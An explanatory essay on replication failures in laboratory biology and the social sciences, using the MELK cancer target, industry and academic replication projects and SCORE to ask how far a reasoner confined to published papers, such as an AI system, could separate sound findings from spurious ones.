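# How far unreliable published research limits reasoning from existing knowledge

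## The question and what makes a published finding reliable

Published research is reliable to the degree that its findings hold up when someone checks them. Since the 2010s, groups of researchers have repeated large numbers of published studies. Roughly half of the findings they tested in the social and behavioural sciences held up, and laboratory biology also has problems with reliability.

The question is how far errors in published research would mislead a literature-confined reasoner, meaning a person or an AI system that may use every published paper and dataset but may not run new experiments, and whether better analysis could separate the sound findings from the spurious ones. Such a reasoner cannot repeat an experiment it doubts, as a laboratory scientist can. Forecasts of how fast AI could advance science depend partly on the answer, because an AI system can read and reason much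 faster than cells grow or patients recover. That speed helps a great deal if the existing literature already holds most of what a discovery needs, but if the literature is wrong in ways that its text does not reveal, progress depends on how fast laboratories can run experiments.

### A drug target chosen from the papers alone

Suppose that at the start of 2017 the reasoner must choose a protein for a cancer drug to block. One candidate is MELK (maternal embryonic leucine zipper kinase), an enzyme that many tumours make in unusually large amounts. Settleman, Sawyers and Hunter (2018), in *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer*, counted 33 articles, the first from 2005, in favour of MELK as a target. In 20 of them researchers found raised MELK levels in tumours, and in 15 they linked high levels to a poor prognosis. In 23 they lowered MELK with RNA interference,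 a technique that destroys a gene's messenger RNA before the cell can make protein from it, and the cancer cells grew less well. In 19 they got a similar result with small-molecule inhibitors. Companies also had four clinical trials of one inhibitor, OTS167, under way or planned.

Then Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017), in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, disabled the MELK gene itself. They used CRISPR, which introduces mutations at a chosen place in the DNA, on 13 cancer cell lines, and the cells kept growing as before. In one melanoma line, the population doubled every 16.8 hours with MELK mutated and every 16.9 hours with it intact. The drug OTS167 still worked on cells that had lost MELK. In one breast cancer line, the dose that halved growth averaged 11 nanomolar with the gene mutated and 10 with it intact, so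 the drug must act on something else. Some of the scientists behind a 2014 paper supporting MELK as a cancer dependency then ran their own CRISPR experiments and agreed with Lin and colleagues. They concluded that the reagents in their earlier work had probably affected other genes as well.

Some warnings were already in print. Lin and colleagues note that earlier papers disagreed about which stage of cell division MELK inhibition disturbed, and about whether one class of breast cancer cells responded to it at all. They also reviewed four existing screens, in which other groups had switched off large sets of genes one by one across many cell lines. The screens identified several other enzymes of cell division as essential, but never MELK. Lin and colleagues do not treat screens as decisive, because the method produces artefacts. A careful reader could therefore have become less confident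 in the claims for MELK, perhaps much less, but a strong case against them required a new experiment. Jangir, Patidar and colleagues (2026), in *The role of MELK in cancer*, still describe an active debate, which they trace to conflicts between RNA interference and CRISPR results and to inhibitors that are not selective enough.

### Reproducibility, robustness, replicability and validity

MELK's supporters had repeated one another's results many times, so the terms for repeating research need care. Researchers have used them loosely, including at the Center for Open Science, a US non-profit that has run several large repeat-the-study projects. Its *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025) acknowledges that the Center called some of these "reproducibility projects" although the teams collected new data. The Center now uses the definitions in *A Brief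 Glossary of Terms about Repeatability* (Nosek and colleagues, 2025).

Testing reproducibility means repeating the original analysis on the original data, for example by rerunning the calculation on the same growth measurements and checking whether it gives the reported number. Testing robustness means keeping the data and varying the analysis within reason, for example by using a different rule for discarding outlying measurements. Testing replicability means addressing the same question with independent data, which need not come from a new experiment. Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, attempted to replicate findings from 164 papers, and for 66 of them they used existing data that the original researchers had not used. Someone confined to the literature can therefore attempt some replications, where suitable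 data exist.

Validity is the separate question of whether a result means what its authors say it means. Lin and colleagues replicated earlier groups' observation that OTS167 stops cancer cells from growing. But the claim researchers built on it, that the cells stop growing because they need MELK, is invalid in the cell lines Lin and colleagues tested.

### P-values, effect sizes and power

Most published experimental findings come with a statistical test. Suppose cells that receive a drug grow more slowly than cells that do not. Growth varies from dish to dish even without the drug, so the researcher calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the drug did nothing and the assumptions of the test held. By convention, a result with a p-value under 0.05 is "statistically significant". The chance that the finding is false also depends on how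 plausible the drug's effect was beforehand and on how many other comparisons the researcher tried, so a p-value of 0.03 does not mean that this chance is 3%.

An effect size measures how large a difference or association is on a stated scale. A common scale is Pearson's r, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear association. The square of r is the share of variation that two quantities have in common, so an r of 0.25 corresponds to about 6%. A p-value depends on both the size of the effect and the size of the sample, so a trivial effect becomes statistically significant if the sample is large enough.

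Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. A study with 124 participants has about an 80% chance of a significant result if the true correlation is 0.25, but only about a 20% chance if it is 0.10. Detecting the smaller correlation with 80% power would take about 780 participants. A statement of power is therefore incomplete without the effect size it assumes. Tyner and colleagues report a median power of 99.6% for their replications, but this figure applies to effects as large as those in the original papers. Their median sample was 545. In a simple test of a correlation, a sample of that size would almost never miss an r of 0.25, but would miss an r of 0.10 about one time in three.

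### Where the definitions come under strain

A confounded result, one in which a third factor produces the association, can replicate every time. Settleman and colleagues think that the many measurements of high MELK in tumours are probably sound. But cells make more MELK as they divide, so any fast-growing tumour will tend to contain a lot of it whether or not it needs the protein. The laboratory that ran the CRISPR experiments came to the same view in *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity*. More tumour surveys would find the same correlation without strengthening the case for a drug. Nosek and Errington (2020), in *What is replication?*, note that richer countries have more obese people on average and that people in richer countries live longer. Both claims could replicate reliably, but replicating them would not expose the mistake of concluding that obesity lengthens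 life. *Perspectives on scientific error*, a 2023 article, warns that too much direct replication can lead to "precise but wrong answers". It recommends triangulation, the use of several methods whose biases differ, and the CRISPR experiments provided such a method for MELK. A reasoner confined to the literature can triangulate only among methods that somebody has already applied.

Conversely, a replication can miss a true effect. If the real correlation is 0.10 and five groups each test it on 124 people, four of the five will probably find no statistically significant correlation. A reader who counted successes and failures would dismiss a real effect.

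Other findings are true only under conditions that nobody wrote down. Otto Loewi showed with frogs that the vagus nerve releases a chemical that inhibits the heart, which suggested that nerves signal chemically. He and others later failed to repeat the result. According to Nosek and Errington, this was because Loewi had used winter frogs, and the heart's response is far harder to demonstrate in summer frogs. Settleman and colleagues list similar factors that can make the "same" cells behave differently in two laboratories, including the source of the serum, the density of the cells on the plate and the number of generations a line has spent in culture. In *Murine mammary stem/progenitor cell isolation*, researchers who followed published fast protocols for extracting cells from mouse mammary tissue obtained very few of one type they wanted. They thought the protocols were hard to get right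 without every detail from the people who devised them. If the frog papers had all carried dates, a reader with enough reports of successes and failures might have spotted the seasonal pattern, but reading more papers cannot reveal a deciding detail that none of them includes.

### What a failed replication shows

Nosek and Errington (2017) write in *Making sense of replications* that a failed replication lowers confidence in the original result without showing that it was incorrect. The original may have been a false positive, the replication may have been a false negative, or a difference between the studies that everyone thought irrelevant may have mattered. They add that the results rarely show clearly which explanation is right.

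How much a failed replication should lower confidence in a claim depends partly on the replication's power. Suppose a claim is as likely true as false, and a replication has a 5% chance of a positive result when there is no effect. If the replication has 80% power and fails, the probability that the claim is true falls from 50% to about 17%. With 20% power, it falls only to about 46%, so the failure is very weak evidence against the claim. With 99% power, it falls to about 1%, assuming the replication met every condition the effect needs. If there is a one-in-ten chance that it missed one, the probability falls only to about 10%. A larger sample does not reduce the doubt about whether those conditions were met.

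This doubt is open to abuse, because a scientist attached to a claim can always propose another hidden condition. In response, Nosek and Errington's 2020 paper defines a replication as a study for which any outcome would count as evidence about the earlier claim, and says researchers should commit to this before they see the result. They concede that nobody can know for certain that an earlier finding was a false positive, but repeated failures to replicate it narrow the circumstances in which the claim could still hold, sometimes until it no longer matters. A successful replication isn't conclusive either, because both studies could have drawn unrepresentative samples by chance or, as with MELK, used the same faulty tool.

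### Several defensible measures of success

All this assumes that people can agree on whether a replication succeeded. Agreement between two studies comes in degrees, and Peels (2019), in *Replicability and replication in the humanities*, ranks them from the same direction of effect, through a similar size, to a similar size with a similar p-value or interval. Take an original study with an r of 0.25 in a sample of 206 and a replication with an r of 0.10 in a sample of 545, the median values in Tyner and colleagues' project. Five reasonable questions give these answers. (A 95% confidence interval is, loosely, the range of true values compatible with the data; a prediction interval is the range in which a new study's estimate should fall if both studies measure the same effect.)

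| Question | Answer for this pair | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Is the replication significant, in the same direction? | Yes, p is about 0.02 | Success |
| Does the original effect lie in the replication's confidence interval? | No, the interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18 | Failure |
| Does the replication effect lie in the original's confidence interval? | No, the interval runs from 0.12 to 0.37 | Failure |
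| Does the replication effect lie in the prediction interval? | Yes, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.39 | Success, barely |
| Do the two studies combined give a significant effect? | Yes, with a combined r of about 0.14 | Success |

Tyner and colleagues applied 13 such measures and got success rates between 28.6% and 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%. Combining the original and the replication gave the highest rate, because the combined result includes the original evidence of success. They suggest that such a measure may be useful only when it is safe to assume that journals did not favour positive results. Measures that compare effect sizes gave some of the lowest rates, partly because they count a replication as a failure when its effect is much larger than the original, as well as when it is much smaller. These measures suit cases where the exact size matters. Someone choosing a drug target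 needs to know whether blocking the protein slows the tumour enough to help a patient, so an effect at 40% of its reported size could pass the significance test and still be too small for the project to succeed.

### Four sources of unreliable findings

The reasons a finding fails matter to a reasoner limited to the literature because they leave different traces. *How can we make sound replication decisions* (Davis-Stober and colleagues, 2025) lists results that do not replicate separately from results that are untrustworthy because of data manipulation and fraud. The reasons for failure can be divided further, into four kinds.

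Honest error includes wrong formulas, mislabelled columns and tests that do not suit the design. Anyone who has the data and code can find many such mistakes by rerunning the analysis, and some are visible in the published numbers alone. But a laboratory mistake, such as swapping two tubes, may leave no trace.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every published number is accurate, because researchers or journals have left out other results. It is seldom detectable in a single paper but can be in a large set of papers. In a sample of 200 papers, Tyner and colleagues estimated that 2,747 of 3,066 claims, or 89.6%, had significant results. If every claim were true and every study had 80% power, the expected share would be 80%.

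Fabrication ranges from a few altered data points to whole papers that businesses write for sale. Careless fabricators make mistakes such as reporting averages that no real sample could yield or using the same image twice. But a careful fabricator can imitate the statistics of honest work, and then readers may find no evidence of fabrication in the paper itself.

Faulty materials are the hardest of the four to detect from a paper's text, because researchers in good faith describe their materials as labelled. Settleman and colleagues judge that the scientists behind the early MELK papers were generally well intentioned. They also cite an analysis of more than 8,500 purchased small-molecule compounds, 29% of which failed quality control, and note that most laboratories cannot easily run such checks. Sometimes the literature does contain the correction. In 2014 Heinemann and co-workers published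 strong evidence that an inhibitor called GSK-J1/J4 was less selective than earlier work had claimed, yet more than a dozen later papers still based their conclusions on its selectivity. A reasoner who had read everything could discount all of those papers, which their own reviewers evidently did not do, but it could not discount results from a bad batch of a compound that nobody had tested.

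## How often laboratory biology findings hold up when repeated

The MELK papers are one case, and anyone judging an unfamiliar claim needs to know how often such claims fail. The earliest counts for laboratory biology came from drug companies, which often repeat published experiments before they invest in a target.

### Bayer and Amgen

*Believe it or not* (Prinz, Schlange and Asadullah, 2011) reviewed 67 projects in which scientists at the German company Bayer had followed up published evidence about drug targets. Forty-seven concerned cancer, and the others women's health or cardiovascular disease. The scientists responsible compared the published data with their own and found complete agreement in about 20–25% of the projects. In almost two-thirds, they found conflicts that considerably delayed the project or, in most of these cases, ended it.

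Exact copies of published experiments also failed at Bayer, and results that held up carried over to other models, so the changes its scientists sometimes made, such as using other cell lines, seem unlikely to fully explain the conflicts. Prinz and colleagues found no significant correlation between whether a result held up and the journal's impact factor, the number of papers on the target or the number of independent groups that published them. If there is no such correlation, a reader who has only the papers can't rely on the number of independent confirmations to judge a claim. But the evidence is thin, because with 67 projects, a true correlation of 0.25 would reach significance only about half the time.

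At Amgen, a US biotechnology company, scientists in the haematology and oncology department tried to confirm the findings of 53 papers they regarded as landmarks, and succeeded with six (11%). They had deliberately picked papers that described something completely new, such as a fresh approach to attacking cancers, and they expected some to fail. They counted a finding as not reproduced if it was not robust enough to drive a drug-development programme. Begley (2014), who had headed the research, dated it to 2002–2012 in slides for the US president's science advisers. A critic at Science-Based Medicine, a website about evidence in medicine, thought the Amgen scientists should not have been so amazed, since research is always messy. That is a fair complaint about tone, but it doesn't change the result. The 11% success rate is useful to anyone building on novel claims, though it would be a poor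 estimate for cancer biology as a whole.

Neither company published the details that would let outsiders check its count. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, attribute this to commercial secrecy and note that it makes the reasons for the failures hard to establish. Outsiders cannot tell whether a failed attempt used too few samples, or whether the failing papers shared a feature that readers could have noticed. A reasoner limited to the literature can therefore use the two figures as rough base rates, but not to discount any particular paper. Checking for retractions would not have helped either, because as far as Prinz and colleagues knew, no journal had retracted any of the studies behind the Bayer projects and nobody suspected them of being flawed.

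Two efforts outside cancer gave similarly low rates, according to Errington and colleagues. The ALS Therapy Development Institute tested more than 100 potential drugs for the motor neurone disease ALS in a mouse model in which earlier researchers had reported slower disease. None worked, and eight also failed in clinical trials, which involved thousands of participants and cost millions. In FORE-SCI, a programme that repeated animal research on spinal cord injury, two of 12 replications clearly agreed with the original. One of the two worked only under restricted conditions of injury, and the other showed a much weaker effect.

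### What the cancer papers left out

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which the Center for Open Science ran with the company Science Exchange from 2013 to 2020, aimed to produce figures on replication that outsiders could examine. The team chose 53 highly cited and widely read papers from 2010–2012, most of them from the *Nature* and *Cell* families of journals, and picked 193 experiments from them, favouring those that supported the main conclusions. Reviewers had to approve each protocol before laboratory work began, which limited the team's freedom to pick favourable analyses afterwards. The team finished 50 of the 193 experiments, from 23 papers.

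The other 143 experiments were not completed, partly because published papers omit so much detail. Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) report in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* that they could not write a complete protocol for any of the 193 experiments from the paper alone. For 17 they needed only a few clarifications, such as catalogue numbers and the density of cells on the plate. For ten they needed extensive clarification. For one of these, the original authors had not stated how many cells they injected into each mouse, on which days they took the measurements or how they calculated the ratios they reported. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41% of the experiments, but for 32% they were no help at all or never replied.

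Data were even scarcer. The team found at least some open data for four of the 193 experiments, and the original authors shared raw data for 31 more and summary figures for 27. For the remaining 131 (68%), the team had no data beyond what was in the paper. In 53 experiments the original authors had reported only representative images or graphs, so the team had to estimate the effect size from those. Two-thirds of the experiments needed changes to their approved protocols after work had started, and the team could make only 41% of those changes.

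Someone reasoning only from published papers is worse off than this team, because they cannot write to anyone for the missing details. Useful evidence can also be missing from papers for trivial reasons. In one case the original authors sent the team the results of an extra test they had left out because the journal limited the number of supplementary figures.

### The results of the 50 experiments

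The 50 experiments yielded 158 effects to compare with the originals. The original researchers had reported 136 of these as positive, meaning that a treatment or gene made a difference, and 22 as null. Errington and colleagues expressed effects as standardised mean differences, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of the measurements. Among the 97 positive effects for which they had numbers from both studies, the median fell from 2.96 in the originals to 0.43 in the replications, a drop of 85%. The replication effect was smaller in 94 of the 97 pairs. If the original estimates had been accurate, about half of the replications should have found larger effects.

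Of those 97 replications, 42 (43%) were statistically significant in the same direction as the original, 48 were not significant, and seven were significant in the opposite direction. If each replication had measured the same underlying effect as its original, about 87% should have been significant in the same direction.

The team also combined five tests, which cover the same five questions as the table of measures in the previous section. For null effects, they adapted the two significance tests so that finding no effect counted as agreement. Of the 112 positive and null effects, 51 (46%) passed at least three tests. The rate was 80% for null effects and 40% for positive ones. A null effect passes easily if the replication fails to detect a real effect, so 40% is the better guide to whether a reported effect will reappear. Of the 97 positive effects, 13 passed all five tests and 21 passed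 none.

Animal experiments did much worse than work on cells. Only 3 of 25 positive animal effects were significant in the same direction when repeated, against 39 of 72 other positive effects. Errington and colleagues think this is probably because of the size of the original effects. The animal effects were originally smaller, with a median of 1.61 against 3.65, and both kinds shrank by roughly the same proportion, so the animal effects more often ended up too small to detect. Across the whole set, larger original effects tended to have larger replication effects (rank correlation 0.47). Readers can use this, since the size of an effect is usually easier to find in a paper than the quality of the work.

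The original researchers reported the usual signs of careful work too rarely for these to help predict which findings would hold up. Across the 15 animal experiments, they reported assigning animals to groups at random in one. They never reported fixing the sample size in advance or blinding, which means keeping whoever measures the outcome unaware of which animals were treated.

### A random sample from Brazil

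Famous cancer papers may differ from ordinary research. The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative, a network of laboratories across Brazil, drew on a broader pool of papers, published from 1998 to 2017, in which at least half of the authors had Brazilian affiliations. The organisers chose three common methods: the MTT assay, which estimates the number of living cells from a colour change; RT-PCR, which measures how active a gene is; and the elevated plus maze, in which a rodent that avoids the open arms is taken to be anxious. They took 20 experiments per method from a randomised list and assigned each to three laboratories. Every experiment had to use only commercially available materials and have a significant result mentioned in the paper's title or abstract.

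The replicating laboratories did not know which paper they were repeating or what the original result was. The organisers copied the methods from each paper into a protocol and marked the gaps, which the laboratories filled from their own experience. Fifty-six laboratories completed 143 of the 180 planned replications. A committee that did not see the results judged which replications were valid and excluded 53, for reasons such as departures from the protocol and samples that were too small. That left 90 replications covering 45 experiments, and only nine of those experiments still had all three replications.

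The success rates on the five measures in the team's main analysis were as follows.

- The original estimate lay within the prediction interval from the replications in 17 of 39 experiments (44%).
- The combined replication estimate lay within the original's confidence interval in 13 of 45 (29%).
- The combined replication estimate was significant in the original direction in 9 of 45 (20%).
- At least half of the individual replications were significant in that direction in 10 of 45 (22%).
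- At least half of the laboratories considered the original result replicated in 19 of 45 (42%).

Twelve experiments (27%) succeeded on at least half of the applicable measures. The organisers then reran the analysis with every combination of measure, sample and statistical method they thought defensible. The success rate ranged from 0 to 78%, with a median of 25% and half of the values between 19% and 33%.

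In the Brazilian project, the typical difference between treated and untreated groups was 80% in the original papers and 8% in the replications. Some shrinkage was inevitable, because the organisers selected only significant results, and a small study reaches significance most easily when chance has exaggerated the effect. The size of the fall also helps in interpreting the cancer project, which used standardised differences. These can shrink because the measurements scatter more widely, even if the gap between the averages stays the same. The Brazilian project compared the averages directly, so wider scatter cannot by itself explain the fall in its results.

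Scatter was nevertheless a serious problem. In 33 of the 45 experiments, the measurements varied more in the replication than in the original paper, and for RT-PCR the original scatter was typically about a quarter as large. The replicating laboratories may have had poorer technical control, or the original researchers may have dropped outliers, mislabelled their error bars or counted near-identical samples as independent. The extra scatter left the replications with less power than planned. Among the 35 experiments with at least 80% power to detect the original difference, the rates on the first three measures were 38%, 31% and 26%.

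The organisers also made errors in compiling the data, which they discovered after releasing a first version of the results. They revised the figures for 26 replications, or 18% of the total. The rates given here come from the corrected 2026 version.

### Claims about fruit fly immunity

Bruno Lemaitre's group at EPFL, a university in Lausanne, got a more favourable result when they checked claims about how *Drosophila* fruit flies fight bacteria and fungi. They extracted the main claims from 400 articles published between 1959 and 2011, then searched later publications for evidence for or against each one. This is conceptual replication, in which a claim counts as supported if other evidence agrees with it, even if nobody has repeated the original experiment. They concluded that most of the claims hold up.

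The group did much of this work by reading, as someone reasoning only from published papers would, and their cases show how much reading can reveal. In 1997 researchers reported that a gene called *18-wheeler* helps flies to sense bacteria. The paper was widely cited, but a 2002 study showed that losing the gene harms the fly's development and affects immunity only indirectly. Anyone who had read both papers could have dropped the claim. Similarly, early experiments suggested that LPS, a component of bacterial cell walls, triggers one of the fly's immune pathways, but later experiments with highly purified components found that a different molecule does so.

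Many claims, however, had no follow-up. The group tested about 55 of these in the laboratory, often with better tools than the original researchers had. One was a 2005 report that a gene called *wntD* restrains part of the immune response in adult flies. Existing data already gave a reason for doubt, because the gene is strongly active in early embryos but not in adults, though infection might switch it on. Stronger evidence came from an independent mutant, which responded to infection normally. The group suspects that the original mutant flies differed from the comparison flies in some other gene. The group also tested a 2002 report that stray DNA triggers fly immunity. The effect vanished when they crossed the original mutant flies with a different stock, a result that a reader could not have known from the papers.

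### Why the rates differ

The projects sampled different kinds of finding and set different conditions for success.

| Project | Findings chosen | Condition for success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayer | Published drug targets of interest to the company | Published data completely in line with the company's own | About 20–25% of 67 projects |
| Amgen | "Landmark" papers, picked for novelty | Robust enough to drive a drug programme | 6 of 53 (11%) |
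| ALS | Potential drugs, in one mouse model | The drug works in the mice | None of more than 100 |
| Spinal cord injury | Published animal research | Clear agreement with the original | 2 of 12 |
| Cancer Biology | Key experiments from high-impact papers, 2010–2012 | At least three of five statistical tests | 46% of 112 effects; 40% of positive ones |
| Brazil | Random sample using three common methods | At least half of the applicable measures | 12 of 45 (27%) |
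| Fly immunity | Claims in 400 articles, 1959–2011 | Later evidence by any method supports the claim | Most claims |

The fly result is the outlier, partly because Lemaitre's group tested broad claims rather than single experiments. A broad claim can be true even if one experiment supporting it was a fluke, because the researchers may have had other good evidence or guessed right. The organisers in Brazil chose the first significant comparison in each paper, which was often a preliminary experiment or a low dose, so a failure to replicate it does not necessarily undermine the paper's main conclusion. Two features of the fly review also make the field look more reliable than it is. Scientists have little motivation to publish contradictory results, as Lemaitre's group acknowledge, so a literature search finds confirmations more readily than refutations. Some of the confirmations also came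 from the laboratories that made the original claims. The group concede that their choice and assessment of claims could not be fully objective.

Counting repeated replications separately, 39% of the Cancer Biology project's replications of positive findings were significant in the original direction, compared with 20% in the Brazilian project. The Brazilian team lists several possible reasons for the difference. Its papers came from the general literature, while the cancer project used highly cited ones. The cancer project had help from original authors and used commercial laboratories, while academic laboratories did the Brazilian replications without that help. The fields and countries also differed. Two projects are too few to separate these explanations. In both, the replication rates for positive findings were mostly below the roughly one half that Tyner and colleagues found for the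 social and behavioural sciences.

### Objections to the replication projects

When a replication fails, bench scientists often suspect that the people doing it lacked the necessary skill. Errington and colleagues reply that they hired laboratories with relevant expertise, used the original materials where they could and had experts review the protocols. Success was not consistently associated with the type of laboratory, the sharing of materials or the quality of the original authors' advice. They also cite psychology, where critics blamed poor protocols for failed replications, but new attempts with improved protocols did no better. The psychology result may not apply to cell culture, which depends more on technique.

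The Brazilian results give some support to the objection that replications may fail because of mistakes by the laboratories repeating the work. A committee that could not see the results judged how far each laboratory departed from the protocol. Larger departures went with larger drops in effect size, although the correlation was weak (0.27) and was one of many the team tested. But the original papers differed from the replications by more than replications of the same experiment differed from one another, typically by a factor of 1.21. This points to causes in the published work, such as selective reporting. The team add that their laboratories resemble those that produced the original findings, so Brazilian researchers have trouble repeating each other's work whichever side made the mistake. That is enough for a policymaker, but someone deciding whether to believe a particular paper still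 needs to know which side was wrong.

A related complaint is that replicators get one attempt at an experiment that scientists would normally adjust until it ran properly. The Brazilian team recorded departures from the protocol in 95% of replications, and many laboratories said they could not have foreseen the problems without having worked with the cells or animals. The team accept that a single attempt probably underestimates replicability, but they think repeated adjustment can overestimate it, because people tend to stop adjusting when they get the answer they expect.

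Errington and colleagues acknowledge that a handful of experiments is not enough to judge a paper, and say they reached a definitive understanding of "precisely zero" of the original findings. They chose instead to learn a little about many findings, which tells them more about the field. A more serious limitation is that they finished only 26% of the planned experiments, and they do not know whether the ones they abandoned would have replicated more or less often than the ones they finished.

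The tests may be too strict. The most lenient test in the cancer project, which checked only whether the effect went in the same direction, gave a success rate of 79%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. If real effects always came out in the right direction and the rest fell either way at random, about 58% of the effects were real. This estimate is rough, and probably too high for experiments in which an effect can only be present or absent, because any trace of it counts as a success. It is still higher than the 43% that reached significance, which suggests that some of the "failures" were real effects much smaller than first reported.

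The replications were too small to show whether the effects that failed to replicate were absent or only weak. The median replication of a positive effect used 12 samples. An experiment with 12 samples in two equal groups would almost always detect a standardised difference of 2.96, the median effect in the original experiments. It would detect a difference half as large a little over 60% of the time, and one of 0.43, the median effect in the replications, only about 10% of the time. Errington and colleagues found that the non-significant p-values were spread about as evenly as they would be if all those effects were absent, but with samples this small, weak real effects would produce nearly the same pattern.

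## How often findings in psychology, economics and related fields hold up

Repeating a questionnaire or a computer task usually costs much less than repeating a mouse experiment, so social scientists have been able to check hundreds of published findings, often with larger samples than the original studies had. These checks come closer than those in laboratory biology to measuring how often findings across a whole literature hold up.

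### The projects before 2026

In the Reproducibility Project: Psychology, 270 researchers repeated 100 studies published in three psychology journals in 2008. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Open Science Collaboration, 2015) reported significant results in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. The mean correlation fell from 0.40 in the originals to 0.20 in the replications. The replicating teams judged that 39% of the original results had been replicated. Stronger original evidence, such as a lower p-value, predicted success better than the experience and expertise of either team. The sample leaned towards studies that were easy to repeat, since many of the eligible papers that no team chose needed macaques, people with autism or brain scanners.

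Camerer and colleagues repeated 18 laboratory experiments from two leading economics journals for *Evaluating replicability of laboratory experiments in economics* (2016). Eleven of the replications (61%) produced a significant effect in the original direction, and the effects averaged about two-thirds of their original size.

Some of the same researchers then tested experiments from the two most prestigious general science journals. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) covered all 21 experiments from 2010–2015 that met its criteria, which included a comparison of treatments, adult participants who were easy to recruit and a significant result. The team first collected enough data for 90% power to detect an effect three-quarters of the original size. If an experiment did not replicate, they added participants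 until they had 90% power to detect an effect half the original size. The psychology project had usually repeated the last experiment in each paper, but this team usually repeated the first, because researchers who knew the last would be tested might save their safest result for it. Thirteen of the 21 experiments (62%) replicated. Even in those, the effects were smaller on average than in the original studies, as Grens reported in *Latest Effort to Replicate Psych Studies Yields 62 Percent Success*.

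In one of the 21 papers, Rand and colleagues reported, among other results, that time pressure changes how much people give to a common pot. Critics found that this result came from selection bias and disappeared when they analysed all participants in their assigned groups. A separate multi-laboratory project later failed to replicate it, which anyone with the original data could have foreseen without running an experiment.

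Many Labs 2, which Klein and colleagues published in 2018, retested 28 classic and recent findings on 125 groups of participants, 15,305 people in all, from 36 countries and territories. It tested each finding with the same tasks in about half of the groups. Fifteen findings (54%) were statistically significant in the original direction. The median standardised difference fell from 0.60 in the original studies to 0.15 in the replications.

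### The SCORE replications

Each of these projects covered one discipline or a few journals. SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, covered business, economics, education, political science, psychology and sociology. Its organisers mainly wanted to learn whether people and machines could forecast which claims would replicate, and they needed real outcomes to score the forecasts against. They also reanalysed original data. The replication results appear in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, by Tyner and colleagues.

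The organisers drew 3,900 papers at random from 62 journals, keeping the mix of journals and years from 2009 to 2018. They marked 1,500 as eligible for replication. An eligible claim had to be a positive result about people or human organisations, backed by a statistical test. After that the sample was no longer random, because each replication needed a team with the right expertise, time and money. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24% of the original sample but 35% of the finished replications. Nobody knows whether the expensive studies that teams left out would have held up better or worse.

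Each team wrote a plan before collecting data, and independent reviewers examined it, as did an original author if one agreed to. The teams tested one claim from most papers and several from some, for a total of 274. Tyner and colleagues gave each paper equal weight, so each claim from a paper with three counted as a third of a paper. By the usual criterion, a statistically significant result with the same pattern as the original, 80.8 of 164 papers replicated, or 49.3% (95% confidence interval 43.8–54.7%). Without the weighting, 151 of 274 claims replicated, or 55.1%.

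The median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, and the replication effect was smaller than the original in 80% of papers. If the published effect sizes were right, chance in sampling cannot explain most of the failures, because the replications had a median power of 99.6% to detect effects of those sizes. However, about 14% of the replications had less than 75% power.

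For 16 papers (9.7%), the replication was significant in the opposite direction. Even if none of the original effects existed, chance would have produced only about four such results, so some of these replications probably measured a real difference in the opposite direction or were themselves biased. Neither explanation is consistent with every published effect being either real everywhere or a fluke.

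### Why thirteen measures disagree

Eight of the 13 measures of success cover the full range of rates, from 28.6% to 74.8%.

| Measure | Condition for success | Papers judged | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-analysis | The two studies combined give a significant effect | 153 | 75% |
| Small telescopes | The replication effect is not significantly below one that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting | 157 | 69% |
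| Prediction interval | The replication effect lies within the range expected from both samples | 153 | 51% |
| Significance and pattern | The replication is significant with the original pattern | 164 | 49% |
| Correspondence test | The two effects are the same or differ trivially | 108 | 45% |
| Original's confidence interval | The replication effect lies inside it | 157 | 39% |
| Bayes factor | The new data favour an effect over no effect by more than ten to one | 157 | 35% |
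| Replication's confidence interval | The original effect lies inside it | 157 | 29% |

The small-telescopes measure is nearly as lenient as meta-analysis, though it does not reuse the original result as evidence of success. In the median pair, the original study found an r of 0.25 with 206 people, and the replication found an r of 0.10 with 545. The original study would have had a 33% chance of detecting an r of about 0.11. The replication's r is not significantly lower than that, so the pair passes even though the effect shrank by more than half. A very imprecise replication can also pass, because its wide confidence interval excludes few effect sizes.

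The two confidence-interval measures are strict partly because each treats one of the estimates as exact. Replication samples were typically more than twice as large as the originals, so the interval around the replication estimate is narrower and the original estimate is more likely to fall outside it. This helps explain why the two rates differ by ten percentage points. The measures also cover different sets of papers. For example, the correspondence test includes only 108 of the 164 because the researchers left out indeterminate cases.

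Lakens (2026), a psychologist who writes about statistical inference, objects to treating the 13 as competing alternatives. The SCORE researchers fixed their hypotheses, error rate and sample sizes in advance, as in a conventional hypothesis test. He thinks a replication should test the original study's question on new data without introducing a new statistical question, which would make the 49.3% the relevant figure. That figure doesn't show whether a replicated effect is big enough to be useful. FORRT, a group that promotes training in open research, lists a test for this that compares the replication effect with the smallest effect that would still support the original claim.

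In *Evaluation of replication success*, a reanalysis published in September 2026, López-Nicolás simulated studies like SCORE's and found that, at typical sample sizes, none of the methods could reliably determine whether a single replication had succeeded. Combining the original and replication studies, with a correction for bias in the original, gave more accurate estimates of the effect. In the real data, these corrected estimates were much closer to the replication result than to the original, and the hypothesis of no effect was rejected in 59.2% to 81.3% of pairs, depending on the method. More than half of the published claims may therefore reflect a real effect, though usually one much smaller than the paper reported.

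### The effect of testing only positive results

Replicating only significant results made some shrinkage in effect sizes inevitable, as it did in the Brazilian project. Suppose the true correlation is 0.15 and many groups test it on 206 people each. About 58% of them will get a significant result, and those results will average about 0.20. Replications of those results will average 0.15, a quarter lower. A replicator who plans for 90% power to detect 0.20 will have a little under 70% power to detect 0.15, and so will miss the true effect more often than planned.

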